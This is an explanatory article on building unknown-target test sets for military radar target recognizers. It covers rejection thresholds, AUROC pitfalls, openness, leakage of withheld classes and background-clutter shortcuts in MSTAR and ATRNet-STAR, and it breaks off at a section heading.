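# Constructing unknown-target test sets for military recognizers

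## How military recognizers handle targets they were not trained on

A recognizer is software that assigns a target type, such as T-72 tank or ZIL-131 truck, to an object in a radar, infrared or optical image. The field is called automatic target recognition (ATR). Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, write that its military purposes are to improve intelligence, reduce collateral damage and fratricide, and support autonomous platforms.

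Developers train a recognizer on images of a fixed list of target types, called its library. No library covers everything that can appear in front of the sensor. An object whose type is missing from the library is an unknown target, and the recognizer should label it "unknown" rather than name the library type it most resembles. To measure how often a recognizer does this correctly, testers have to choose a set of objects whose types are outside its library.

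### From sensor image to type name

The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes how a recognizer is usually built. The input is a two-dimensional image with side information, which for an infrared camera on a helicopter can include position, altitude, time, a terrain map and the range measured by laser. A prescreener picks out spots that might be targets. A classifier then discards the clutter among them and assigns each remaining object a category. The output is a report of each object's location and category, with a probability estimate.

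The categories form a tree, in which a T-72 is a kind of tank. Developers can put an "other" label at any level, so a recognizer can report a main battle tank of some type outside the library. An object may therefore be unknown at one level and correctly named one level up. According to the chapter, each program also has to decide whether detecting a military vehicle that is not on the list counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. A program can also put such vehicles in a "don't care" class, which has no effect on the score. Two tests of the same recognizer can therefore score the same unlisted armored car differently.

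The related term "confuser" comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and means a target-like object that testers insert to see whether the recognizer mistakes it for a target. The confuser rejection rate is the share of confusers that the recognizer rejects. Developers may have trained the recognizer on a confuser used in the test, in which case rejecting it is no evidence of how the recognizer handles unknown targets.

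### Why a plain classifier names everything

Most current classifiers are neural networks that end in a step known as softmax. For a library of N types the network computes N raw scores, z₁ to z_N, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The recognizer outputs the type with the largest p. The formula has no term for "none of these". With ten library types, the ten values of p add up to one whether the input is a T-72, a combine harvester or a patch of static. The largest is therefore never below 0.1, and the recognizer always outputs one of the library types.

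Recognizers often favor one library type when shown an unfamiliar object, instead of spreading the probability evenly. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that this happens because training draws boundaries only between the library types. Those boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, including regions with no training images. An object deep inside the T-72's region gets a high T-72 probability even if it is far from every T-72 in the training set.

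Such a classifier relies on the closed-set assumption, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines as the premise that training and test data contain a fixed set of classes and that no others exist. Under the open-set assumption, other classes exist and can appear when the classifier is used, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

### Rejection, the threshold and two kinds of error

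To reject an object, a recognizer needs a score for how unlike the library the object looks, and a cut-off. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, describes this process for a radar recognizer built at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The network divides its raw scores for the image by a constant to flatten them, then converts them to softmax probabilities. The largest probability serves as a measure of how well the object fits the library. If it reaches the threshold, the recognizer reports the target type; otherwise, it abstains. The measure can be reversed to give a novelty score s, such as one minus the largest probability, which is higher for less familiar objects. The recognizer then rejects an object when s is at or above a threshold t.

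Some recognizers instead score an object by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the average training image of each type. Safaei and colleagues train an extra yes-or-no classifier for every library type. The main classifier picks a type, the yes-or-no classifier for that type scores the object, and the recognizer rejects the object if the score is below 0.9.

Whatever the score, the rule can go wrong in two ways. It can accept an unknown target and give it a library name, or it can reject a library target. Two rates, always at a stated threshold, keep track:

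- unknown detection rate D(t) = unknown targets with s ≥ t, divided by all unknown targets
- false rejection rate F(t) = library targets with s ≥ t, divided by all library targets

Lowering the threshold t raises both the unknown detection rate and the rate at which the recognizer rejects library targets. A recognizer that rejects everything detects 100 percent of unknowns but is useless, so neither rate means much without the other. Neither rate counts library targets that the recognizer accepts but mistakes for other library targets.

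Developers have many library images but none of the unknowns to come, so the cautious procedure is to set the threshold t on library images held back for the purpose, so that, say, 5 percent of them score above it. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which deals with radio signals, separately reports the share of unknowns accepted at two thresholds. The first is chosen afterwards on the test data so that 90 percent of known signals pass. The second is the deployed threshold, which is set earlier on validation data, and only its figure describes a system in use.

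*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) likewise scores methods at a single operational threshold fixed on validation data, but that threshold balances naming targets correctly against rejecting unknowns, so setting it requires some unknowns. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, point out that the best threshold shifts with the number and type of unknowns, and on a battlefield nobody knows either in advance.

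### How a high AUROC can hide accepted unknowns

Many papers report neither rate. The most common figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Testers draw the curve by varying t across all its values and plotting D(t) against F(t). The area under it equals the chance that a random unknown gets a higher novelty score than a random library target, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC is appealing because it needs no threshold, but a fielded recognizer uses one, and the AUROC averages over thresholds that its operators will never use.

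Suppose a test has 1,000 library vehicles and 100 unknowns, and recognizer A's novelty scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the unknowns' curve centered 2.33 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.95, which looks excellent. Operators tolerate few false rejections, so the testers set the threshold to reject 1 percent of library vehicles, or ten. That threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the library average, at the center of the unknowns' curve. Half of the unknowns therefore score below it, and the recognizer gives those 50 vehicles library names.

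In the same test, recognizer B scores ninety of the unknowns above every library vehicle. The other ten score just as library vehicles do, perhaps because those ten belong to a type that closely resembles one in the library. Its AUROC is again 0.95 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5).

| Library vehicles rejected, of 1,000 | Unknowns accepted by A, of 100 | Unknowns accepted by B, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
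| 50 | 25 | 9 or 10 |
| 100 | 15 | 9 |

At the strict threshold, A lets through five times as many unknowns as B. A improves quickly as the threshold loosens, but B still misses its last ten at almost any threshold an operator would accept. *Definitions and Performance Measures* makes the general point that curves of totally different shape can enclose the same area.

The share of library names assigned to unknowns also depends on how common unknowns are. At the strict threshold, A assigns 1,040 library names, 990 to library vehicles and 50 to unknowns, so about 5 percent go to unknowns. If unknowns were as common as library vehicles, A would assign a third of its names to unknowns at the same threshold, while D, F and the AUROC would stay the same. The AUROC can therefore mislead when the two groups have different base rates, as *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep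 Neural Networks* (2020) warns.

Recognizers with nearly the same AUROC can differ noticeably in the accuracy of the answers an operator would see. Safaei and colleagues tested visible and infrared images of eight vehicle types, using five chosen at random as the library and the other three as unknowns. On visible images pooled over several distances, a plain softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.947 and their yes-or-no classifiers reached 0.949. When each recognizer had to answer with one of the five names or "unknown", accuracy was 81.1 and 86.3 percent, respectively. Accuracy also falls when a library vehicle is given the wrong library name, so accepted unknowns may not explain all the errors. The AUROC does not measure naming errors, which is why *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) "vigorously discourage[s]" it for recognizers that must both name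 and reject. It is still a fair way to compare novelty scores before a threshold is chosen, and much of the published evidence reports only the AUROC.

### Radar images, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Much of that evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft, drone or satellite sends microwave pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives fine detail at long range. The radar provides its own illumination, so it works at night and in almost any weather. But Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that the equipment is large and expensive, and that its transmissions reveal its location. The images look little like photographs. Corners and flat plates appear as bright points, grainy noise called speckle covers everything, and the same vehicle looks different when it turns or when the depression angle (the angle below the horizontal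 at which the radar points) changes. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can make out the subtle differences. Researchers mostly work with chips, which are small cut-outs that each contain one vehicle.

The standard dataset is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. The radar flew on a Twin Otter aircraft. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) credits Sandia National Laboratories with providing the data. The ten types in common use are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft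 gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The images come from two collections, which matters for anyone who withholds some of the types.

In MSTAR's standard test, developers train on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Networks have scored about 99 percent on it for years. The table of serial numbers in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's survey lists three individual vehicles each for the BMP-2 and the T-72, but only one for each of the other eight types. For most of MSTAR, then, a network can identify the type by recognizing the same vehicle it was trained on, at nearly the same depression angle.

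*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, and introduced a larger dataset to replace it.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA | National University of Defense Technology, China |
| Vehicle types | 10, nearly all military | 40, all civilian |
| Background | grass | city, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
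| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
| Images | 14,557 | 194,324 |

Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the last figure counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are actually about 97,000 images. The forty types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles, and only 11 of them appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes. ATRNet-STAR gives testers far more variety in background and viewing angle than MSTAR does, but no new tanks.

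### Near unknowns, far unknowns and familiar vehicles in new conditions

Some unknown targets are harder to detect than others. Valdenegro-Toro calls an unknown "near" if it lies close to the training data in the network's internal representation, where it is easy to confuse with a known class, and "far" if it lies far from that data. For a network trained on Soviet-designed armor, a Soviet-designed personnel carrier missing from the training data is likely to be near, and a handwritten digit should be far.

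Inkawhich tested one recognizer on withheld vehicle types, simulated vehicles and random noise. In each run, seven randomly chosen MSTAR types formed the library, with at most 25 training images per type, and the other three served as unknowns. With 25 images, the AUROC for these withheld types was 0.84. For simulated vehicles it was between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on the simulated background, and for chips of random noise it was 0.995. A tester could therefore make this recognizer look anywhere from mediocre to almost perfect at detecting unknowns just by choosing which unknowns to use.

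This ordering does not always hold. Those figures come from a classifier that was also trained to spread its probability evenly across classes when shown any of about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, mostly of ships. Without that training, the withheld types still gave 0.82, but random noise gave 0.21. This means that in about four out of five comparisons, the classifier rated noise as more like a library vehicle than an actual library vehicle. An input that seems outlandish to a person is therefore not necessarily far from the known vehicles for the network. Inkawhich calls the result surprising and does not explain it.

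An unknown target's distance from the known ones also depends on which types are in the library. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types (2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70) and used the other five as unknowns, and the largest softmax probability separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, keeping the same ten types and the same images, the separation became much worse.

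A library vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle or against an unfamiliar background may also get a high novelty score, although its type is in the library. In an unknown-target test, rejecting it is a false rejection. Inkawhich found that, after training at a depression angle of 17°, library types at 30° scored about as low on library fit as withheld types did. A threshold strict enough to catch the withheld types would have rejected most of the library vehicles at the new angle. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a similar result for SAMPLE, a set of real and simulated radar images of ten military vehicle types. For one network, an outlier test that flagged under 2 percent of its reference images flagged 66 to 75 percent of the original SAMPLE images. The networks on average classified the original images very well, so rejecting the flagged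 ones would have discarded mostly correct identifications.

Rejecting an image of a known target type would sometimes help the operator. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR and tested them at depression angles missing from the training data. Average accuracy was 57 percent at a gap of 15° and 26 percent at 45°. In another experiment, thirty types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. At the 45° gap, the networks labeled 89.5 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the thirty, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. The networks had no option to answer "unknown", and their wrong labels favored the types with complete data. Shaya proposes passing an image to an analyst when the library has nothing close to its viewing angle. This requires no novelty score because the system already records the angle. No such record reveals a new vehicle type, so testers need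 actual unknowns for that case.

### Where test unknowns come from

Testers obtain unknown targets in three ways. They can use a withheld type, which is one they have data for but leave out of training. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024), for example, trains on seven MSTAR types and withholds the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. Testers can also use a near variant, which either differs from a library vehicle only in version, equipment or modification, as one T-72 differs from another, or belongs to a closely related type. Finally, they can use a rendered object, whose sensor image is computed from a 3D model, so they don't have to find a real vehicle and measure it with radar.

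## Withholding known vehicle types to stand in for unknowns

Most published tests of rejection use withheld types, because a team that already has labeled images can set up such a test without finding a new vehicle or flying the radar again. The test is valid only if nothing about the withheld types reaches the recognizer beforehand, a condition that is easy to break by accident.

The procedure has four steps, shown here with the MSTAR image counts in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*.

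1. The testers divide the ten types into seven library types and three withheld types, here the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72.
2. They delete the withheld types from the training data. Of 2,747 images taken at a depression angle of 17°, 698 go and 2,049 remain.
3. They train the recognizer on what remains and choose every setting, including the rejection threshold, without using any image of a withheld type.
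4. They test on images taken at 15°, of which 1,838 show library types and 587 show withheld types. The unknown detection rate comes from the 587 and the false rejection rate from the 1,838.

Both groups in step 4 come from the same depression angle, so a recognizer cannot use the angle to pick out the unknowns. It might use the background, however, because Shaya found that networks still classified 63.3 percent of ATRNet-STAR images correctly with the vehicle erased.

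Step 3 is awkward because library images show how many library vehicles a given setting rejects, but not how many unknowns it catches. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) gets around this by simulating unknowns during training. It withholds four MSTAR types until the test and trains on the other six. In each training round, four of the six are randomly chosen to form a temporary library, and the other two serve as unknowns. Catching unknowns is probably easier in training than in the test, since a type that serves as an unknown in one round has usually been in the temporary library in others.

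### Openness counts types and nothing else

Papers often describe a split by its "openness". Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training types / (test types + target types))

Training types are those in the training data, test types are all those that appear in the test, and target types are those the recognizer has to name. With seven library types and three withheld ones, there are 7 training types, 10 test types and 7 target types:

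1 − √(14 / 17) = 1 − 0.907 = 0.093, or about 9 percent

A test without unknowns has an openness of zero. The square root makes the value grow gradually as the number of types rises.

| Library types | Unknown types | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 9.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 7 | 32.1% |
| 7 | 993 | 88.2% |

The last row is hypothetical, but it is closer to conditions outside the laboratory. Scheirer and colleagues note that openness approaches 100 percent for almost any unrestricted real problem. The usual MSTAR split is near the closed end of the scale.

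There are 120 ways to withhold three of ten types (10 × 9 × 8 / 6), and the openness formula gives 9.3 percent for all of them, whether the withheld types include the D7 bulldozer or the T-72. But the choice of types can greatly affect how hard the unknowns are to separate. In Lee and Kim's experiment with two groups of five MSTAR types, swapping the known and unknown groups made the unknowns much harder to separate, even though openness stayed at 18.4 percent.

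Openness can even rank tests in an implausible order. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) lists two tests built from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The first splits the ten categories at random into six known and four unknown, and its openness is 13 percent. The second uses the four non-animal categories as known and ten kinds of animal from a related dataset as unknown, and its openness is 33 percent. The second test has the higher openness, although telling a truck from an animal should be easier than telling a cat from a dog, which the first test can require.

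The same weakness affects graphs of accuracy against openness. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* plots results for MSTAR libraries of three to seven types. Each step changes both how many types are unknown and which ones, so either could cause a dip in the curve. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) keeps the library at 15 of the 100 categories in another photograph set and raises the number of unknown categories from 15 to 85. The naming task at least stays the same size as openness rises from 18 to 49 percent.

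### One fixed split or several random ones

Radar papers differ on whether to use one split or average over several. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* uses only the split above. It repeats each experiment three times with the same three types withheld, so the repeats measure chance variation in training but not how much the result depends on which types are withheld. *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* (Giusti, Ghio and colleagues, 2022) also uses a single split. It trains on eight types, including the American M1 and M60 tanks, and withholds the 2S1 and the BMP-2, one of 45 possible pairs.

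Researchers seem to use the fixed MSTAR split more out of habit than for any stated reason. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as a standard three-type subset for ordinary recognition tests, where every target belongs to a known type. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning* cites Safaei and colleagues for its choice of split, but they used a different dataset and chose their splits at random.

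Safaei and colleagues drew at random three of the 56 ways to choose five library types from eight, and ran each split three times. On infrared images taken at 3,000 meters, their own method had an average AUROC of 0.875 ± 0.086, and the next best had 0.870 ± 0.062. The gap between the methods is a small fraction of either spread, so a single split could easily have produced a different average. This does not show that the ranking is wrong, because some of the spread comes from rerunning the training and the same splits may have been hard for both methods. Inkawhich's MSTAR splits were also random. Random splits are the established protocol in photograph research, and *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* reports the standard deviation over five of them.

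A fixed split has the advantage of giving everyone the same test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf complain that MSTAR researchers use so many different setups that they can compare methods directly only on common subsets. Random draws add to that problem unless researchers publish them. With about 2,000 small training images, a team could probably run all 120 splits and report the unknown detection rate for each withheld type separately, though all 120 would still draw on the same ten types.

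### Recognizers that train on some of their confusers

Developers can also teach a recognizer to reject objects by including some in training under the label "unknown". Since rejecting those same objects in a test proves little, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, sort vehicle types into three groups:

- mission targets, ten types that the recognizer should name
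- in-library confusers, three types that appear in training under a shared "unknown" label
- out-of-library confusers, the remaining types, which appear only in the test

Flynn worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the other two at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Measured radar images are expensive, and the three wanted to know how far simulated images and extra computing could replace them. Their dataset, SAMPLE+, adds vehicle types from MSTAR to SAMPLE's pairs of measured and simulated images. They trained on simulated images of the mission targets and in-library confusers, plus 0 to 250 measured ones, and tested on the remaining measured images. For each amount of measured data, they trained 25 networks that were identical except for their random starting weights.

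Each network turns an image into a list of 128 numbers just before its final layer. The novelty score uses the length F of that list, meaning the square root of the sum of the squares. Part of the training penalty works on F directly:

- for a mission target, (50 − F)² if F is below 50, otherwise nothing
- for a confuser, F²

Training therefore pushes the network's outputs toward long lists for mission targets and toward zero for confusers. An out-of-library confuser should also produce a short list, because little in it resembles what the network has learned to link to mission targets. The recognizer averages F over the networks and rejects the object if the average is below a threshold. To name the object, it either averages the networks' outputs or passes them to a small additional network trained to combine them.

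With 250 measured training images, the results were:

| | One network | 25 networks, averaged | 25 networks, combined by another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Accuracy on mission targets, without rejection | 0.862 | 0.922 | 0.918 |
| Overall accuracy, with rejection | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.763 |

Overall accuracy, the share of images in which the recognizer names a mission target correctly or rejects a confuser, stayed near 0.75 even though the AUROC passed 0.95. Flynn and colleagues attribute this mainly to confusers that the recognizer accepted and labeled as one of two particular mission targets. If those confusers belong to one or two types that resemble the two targets, adding networks will not help much. A detection rate for each confuser type would show whether they do.

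The extra networks helped only when there was some measured data. Without any, averaging 25 networks lowered the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.797 and accuracy on mission targets from 0.432 to 0.352. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, but networks trained on the same imperfect simulation also share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

The AUROC may also include some easy cases. The paper defines the test set as every measured image not used in training, so it includes both in-library and out-of-library confusers. The paper gives one AUROC without separating the two groups. If that AUROC pools them, it partly measures how well the networks reject types they were trained to reject.

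In-library confusers also distort the openness formula, because the recognizer trains on types it does not have to name. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three out-of-library confusers. There are then 13 training types, 16 test types and 10 target types, so openness is 1 − √(26 / 26), or zero, although three types are new. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that the formula can also go negative, and replace the number of target types with the number of training types. Their version gives 5 percent here. The two versions agree for the plain split of seven and three.

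### Thresholds tuned on the test unknowns

Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the unknown detection rate minus the false rejection rate. This requires scores for both confusers and mission targets. They set aside part of the training data for validation, but they name no separate confusers for tuning, and the out-of-library confusers occur only in the test data. The threshold therefore appears to come from the test results. This affects the overall accuracy but not the AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold.

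Tuning the threshold this way makes the result look better than it should, because the threshold is fitted to the particular unknowns in the test. Suppose that novelty scores for library vehicles are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for two withheld types are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 3 for type X, which is easy to detect, and 1 for type Y, which is hard. One tester fixes the threshold beforehand so that 5 percent of library vehicles score above it. Another tests each withheld type separately and sets the threshold by Flynn and colleagues' rule each time.

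| | Detected, threshold fixed beforehand | False rejections | Detected, threshold tuned on this type | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 91% | 5% | 93% | 7% |
| Type Y | 26% | 5% | 69% | 31% |

Tuning the threshold hardly matters for the easy type. For the hard one, it raises the unknown detection rate from 26 to 69 percent but also rejects almost a third of the library. Even after subtracting the false rejections, the tuned result looks nearly twice as good, at 38 points against 21. However, operators cannot retune the threshold for each new unknown. If they used the threshold tuned on X and then met Y, they would detect 31 percent.

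Chance adds to the effect because the rule picks the best of many thresholds on one set of images, and that threshold is best partly through luck that will not recur with new images. This problem is smaller when the test contains many images of many types.

Flynn and colleagues chose their threshold with knowledge that a fielded system would lack. Choosing it on a fourth group of vehicle types, used neither for training nor for the final test, would solve this problem. Their rule for choosing the threshold does not maximize accuracy, so another threshold might have given higher overall accuracies than the reported 0.74 and 0.76.

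The same caution applies to any other setting. Flynn and colleagues report that a target length of 50 and a list of 128 numbers were effective, but they don't say on which data. If a developer picks such values by checking the AUROC on the test unknowns, that AUROC rises too, even though it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### When the withheld type is still in the training data

Testers can also leave a withheld type in the data by mistake, which does not always improve the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case found during an audit of a novelty detector for scanned documents. The detector separated memos, the supposed unknowns, from known document types with an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing.

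Memos had been among the training classes all along. The detector measured how far a document was from the bulk of its training data, which included memos, so it rated them as more familiar than new documents of the known kinds. The fault was in the test rather than the detector. Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the network five times and got an average AUROC of 0.911. The AUROCs of two simpler detectors rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924. When other kinds of document were withheld in the same way, the first detector scored between 0.818 and 0.891, so its performance still depended on which class was withheld.

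This example uses documents, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with MSTAR by downloading a network trained on all ten vehicle types, declaring three of them unknown and testing it. Because the network was trained on those three types, its measured detection of unknowns would be lower, and the developer might wrongly discard a good method.

If the withheld type was in training under the label "unknown", the test instead overstates how well the network would reject a new type, as a test on in-library confusers would.

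Balachandran proposes a way to check for the first kind of leak without retraining the network. The tester fits a simple classifier that is given labeled examples of the supposed unknowns, which the detectors are not. If the classifier separates them from the known classes almost perfectly while every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the withheld class has probably leaked. In controlled trials on photographs, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It may work less well on radar chips. Networks trained with labels classify the MSTAR types with about 99 percent accuracy, so a type that has not leaked but is hard to detect could look like a leak.

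### When pretraining has already covered the type

Many developers take a network already trained on a larger collection of images and adapt it to their own library. Deleting the T-72 from the library's training data does not remove it from that earlier collection, so the network may already have learned features that distinguish a T-72 from other vehicles. Those features would make the T-72 easier to reject as an unknown, which should usually raise the score.

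In photograph benchmarks, for example, the standard set of known categories is the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, and researchers often take their unknowns from the larger ImageNet-21K. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares eight networks adapted to the 1,000 categories, several of which had first trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels. For those networks, an "unknown" from ImageNet-21K can belong to a category they were previously trained to identify.

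It is unclear how much seeing the withheld type during pretraining helps a network detect it as unknown. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) confirms that pretraining on larger datasets generally improves the detection of unknowns, and finds that the type of pretraining matters a great deal. But a larger dataset also teaches a network more about images in general, so the improvement may not come from seeing the withheld type. Isolating that effect would require pretraining the same network twice on equally many images, once with the withheld type and once without it. In radar, the risk of such a leak is greatest for networks pretrained on pooled public data, because MSTAR is so widely used that the pool may well include all ten of its vehicle types.

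### When the unknown set contains known objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues also inspected 400 random photographs from each of several common sets of unknowns and counted those that contained an object from the 1,000 known categories. The share was 59.5 percent in a set called Places, 57.0 percent in Species and 2.5 percent in a set of plants. Some errors came from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" among the unknowns and "hay" among the known categories. In other cases, a known object happened to be in the picture, like a plate next to a table knife.

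This contamination lowers the score. If a share c of the supposed unknowns are really library objects, and the recognizer treats them like any other library objects, then

measured detection rate = (1 − c) × true detection rate + c × false rejection rate

In Species, known objects appear in 57 percent of the supposedly unknown images (c = 0.57). On this set, a perfect detector with a false rejection rate of 5 percent would appear to detect only 46 percent of unknowns, and its AUROC would be about 0.72 instead of 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images containing known objects accounted for more than 85 percent of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species. When they removed these images from four popular test sets, the share of unknowns accepted as known fell, in some cases by more than half.

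Contamination can also favor the weaker of two recognizers. One photograph shows a flying fox, an unknown category, with oranges, a known category, in the background. A strong network recognized the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. A weaker one missed them and guessed "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked every image themselves. They concluded that a clean and difficult set requires manual checks, because an automatic filter would have to solve the problem the set is meant to pose.

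Even people make many mistakes when judging whether an image contains a known object. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 474 ImageNet-1K photographs that earlier annotators had marked as belonging to none of the 1,000 categories, and found a known object in 197 of them. They also found that at least 655 of the 50,000 images that researchers use as known test examples show only things outside the 1,000 categories. If a recognizer correctly rejects one of these, the test counts this as a false rejection, which again makes the recognizer look worse than it is. The effect is small here, since the 655 are only 1.3 percent of the images and the best of the adapted networks accepted 64 percent of them.

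Each radar chip contains one vehicle, so stray known objects should be rarer than in photographs. Overlapping labels are a more likely problem. A tester who withholds a vehicle has to check that the library does not contain it under another name, and has to decide how much a version must differ from those in the library to count as unknown.

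## When backgrounds give the withheld vehicles away

A radar chip shows a vehicle and the ground around it, and a novelty score depends on both. If the withheld vehicles stood on different ground from the library vehicles, a recognizer can reject them without detecting anything unusual about the vehicles themselves. The test counts each of those rejections as a detected unknown, although the recognizer might have mistaken the same vehicle for a library type on familiar ground.

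The ground in MSTAR images reveals a lot about which vehicle is present. Shaya reports that Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored high by using clutter (the radar echoes from the ground) that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

The clutter is nearly identical because the vehicles did not move. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that the 17° training images and the 15° test images show the same vehicles in the same configuration at the same positions. The grass beside the ZIL-131 in training is therefore also beside it in the test. Every MSTAR scene is flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) that the grass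 varies in height, density and water content, all of which affect the radar echo.

### Naming a vehicle from the ground around it

Shaya measured the effect on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, whose creators had contrasted it with MSTAR's single grass field. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image classifier pretrained on photographs. Shaya trained it three times on each of four inputs and tested it on the same kind of input:

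- the full chip
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero
- the target only, with everything outside the square set to zero
- the mask position only, a map of the blanked pixels with no radar image at all

Within each experiment, the square is the same size for every vehicle, so it cannot reveal the vehicle's length. The mask position shows whether a vehicle's type can be inferred from its placement in the chip. MSTAR does not need that check because its vehicles are all centered.

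| Input | MSTAR, 10 types | ATRNet-STAR, 40 types |
|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background figure, Shaya blanked the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 chip, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. Blanking only 64 × 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 percent. The clue is therefore spread across the ground and does not come mainly from the strip beside the vehicle, where its shadow and stray reflections are most likely to fall.

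ATRNet-STAR has five kinds of scene, but the background still helps reveal which vehicle is in a chip. The standard split randomly assigns 70 percent of the chips to training and 30 percent to testing, and Shaya notes that chips of the same vehicle from neighboring angles are near-duplicates. A network has therefore usually seen the ground in a test chip during training, which probably explains much of the 63.3 percent.

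These figures show how much a network can learn from the ground alone. An ordinary network also sees the vehicle and may not need the ground. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on full MSTAR chips, then blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy was 98 percent on full chips, 33 percent with the ground hidden and 27 percent with the vehicle hidden, so hiding the ground lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. From the ground alone, the network identified 70 percent of BTR-70 chips correctly but none of the T-72 chips.

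Part of those drops may come from the blacking out itself, since the network was not trained on images with blacked-out areas. Shaya's networks were trained on blanked images, so they avoid that problem, but their training strongly rewarded using any clue in the ground. An ordinary network's reliance on the ground probably lies between the two results.

Li and colleagues used Shapley values to divide eight networks' scores for the correct vehicle type among the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added to the image, taken over every order in which the three regions could be added. Clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total, depending on the network. The 50 percent belonged to the largest network, a ConvNeXt in which the vehicle itself contributed only 27 percent. That network also had the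 highest test accuracy of the eight, 98.2 percent, so high accuracy does not rule out dependence on the background.

### What happens on new ground

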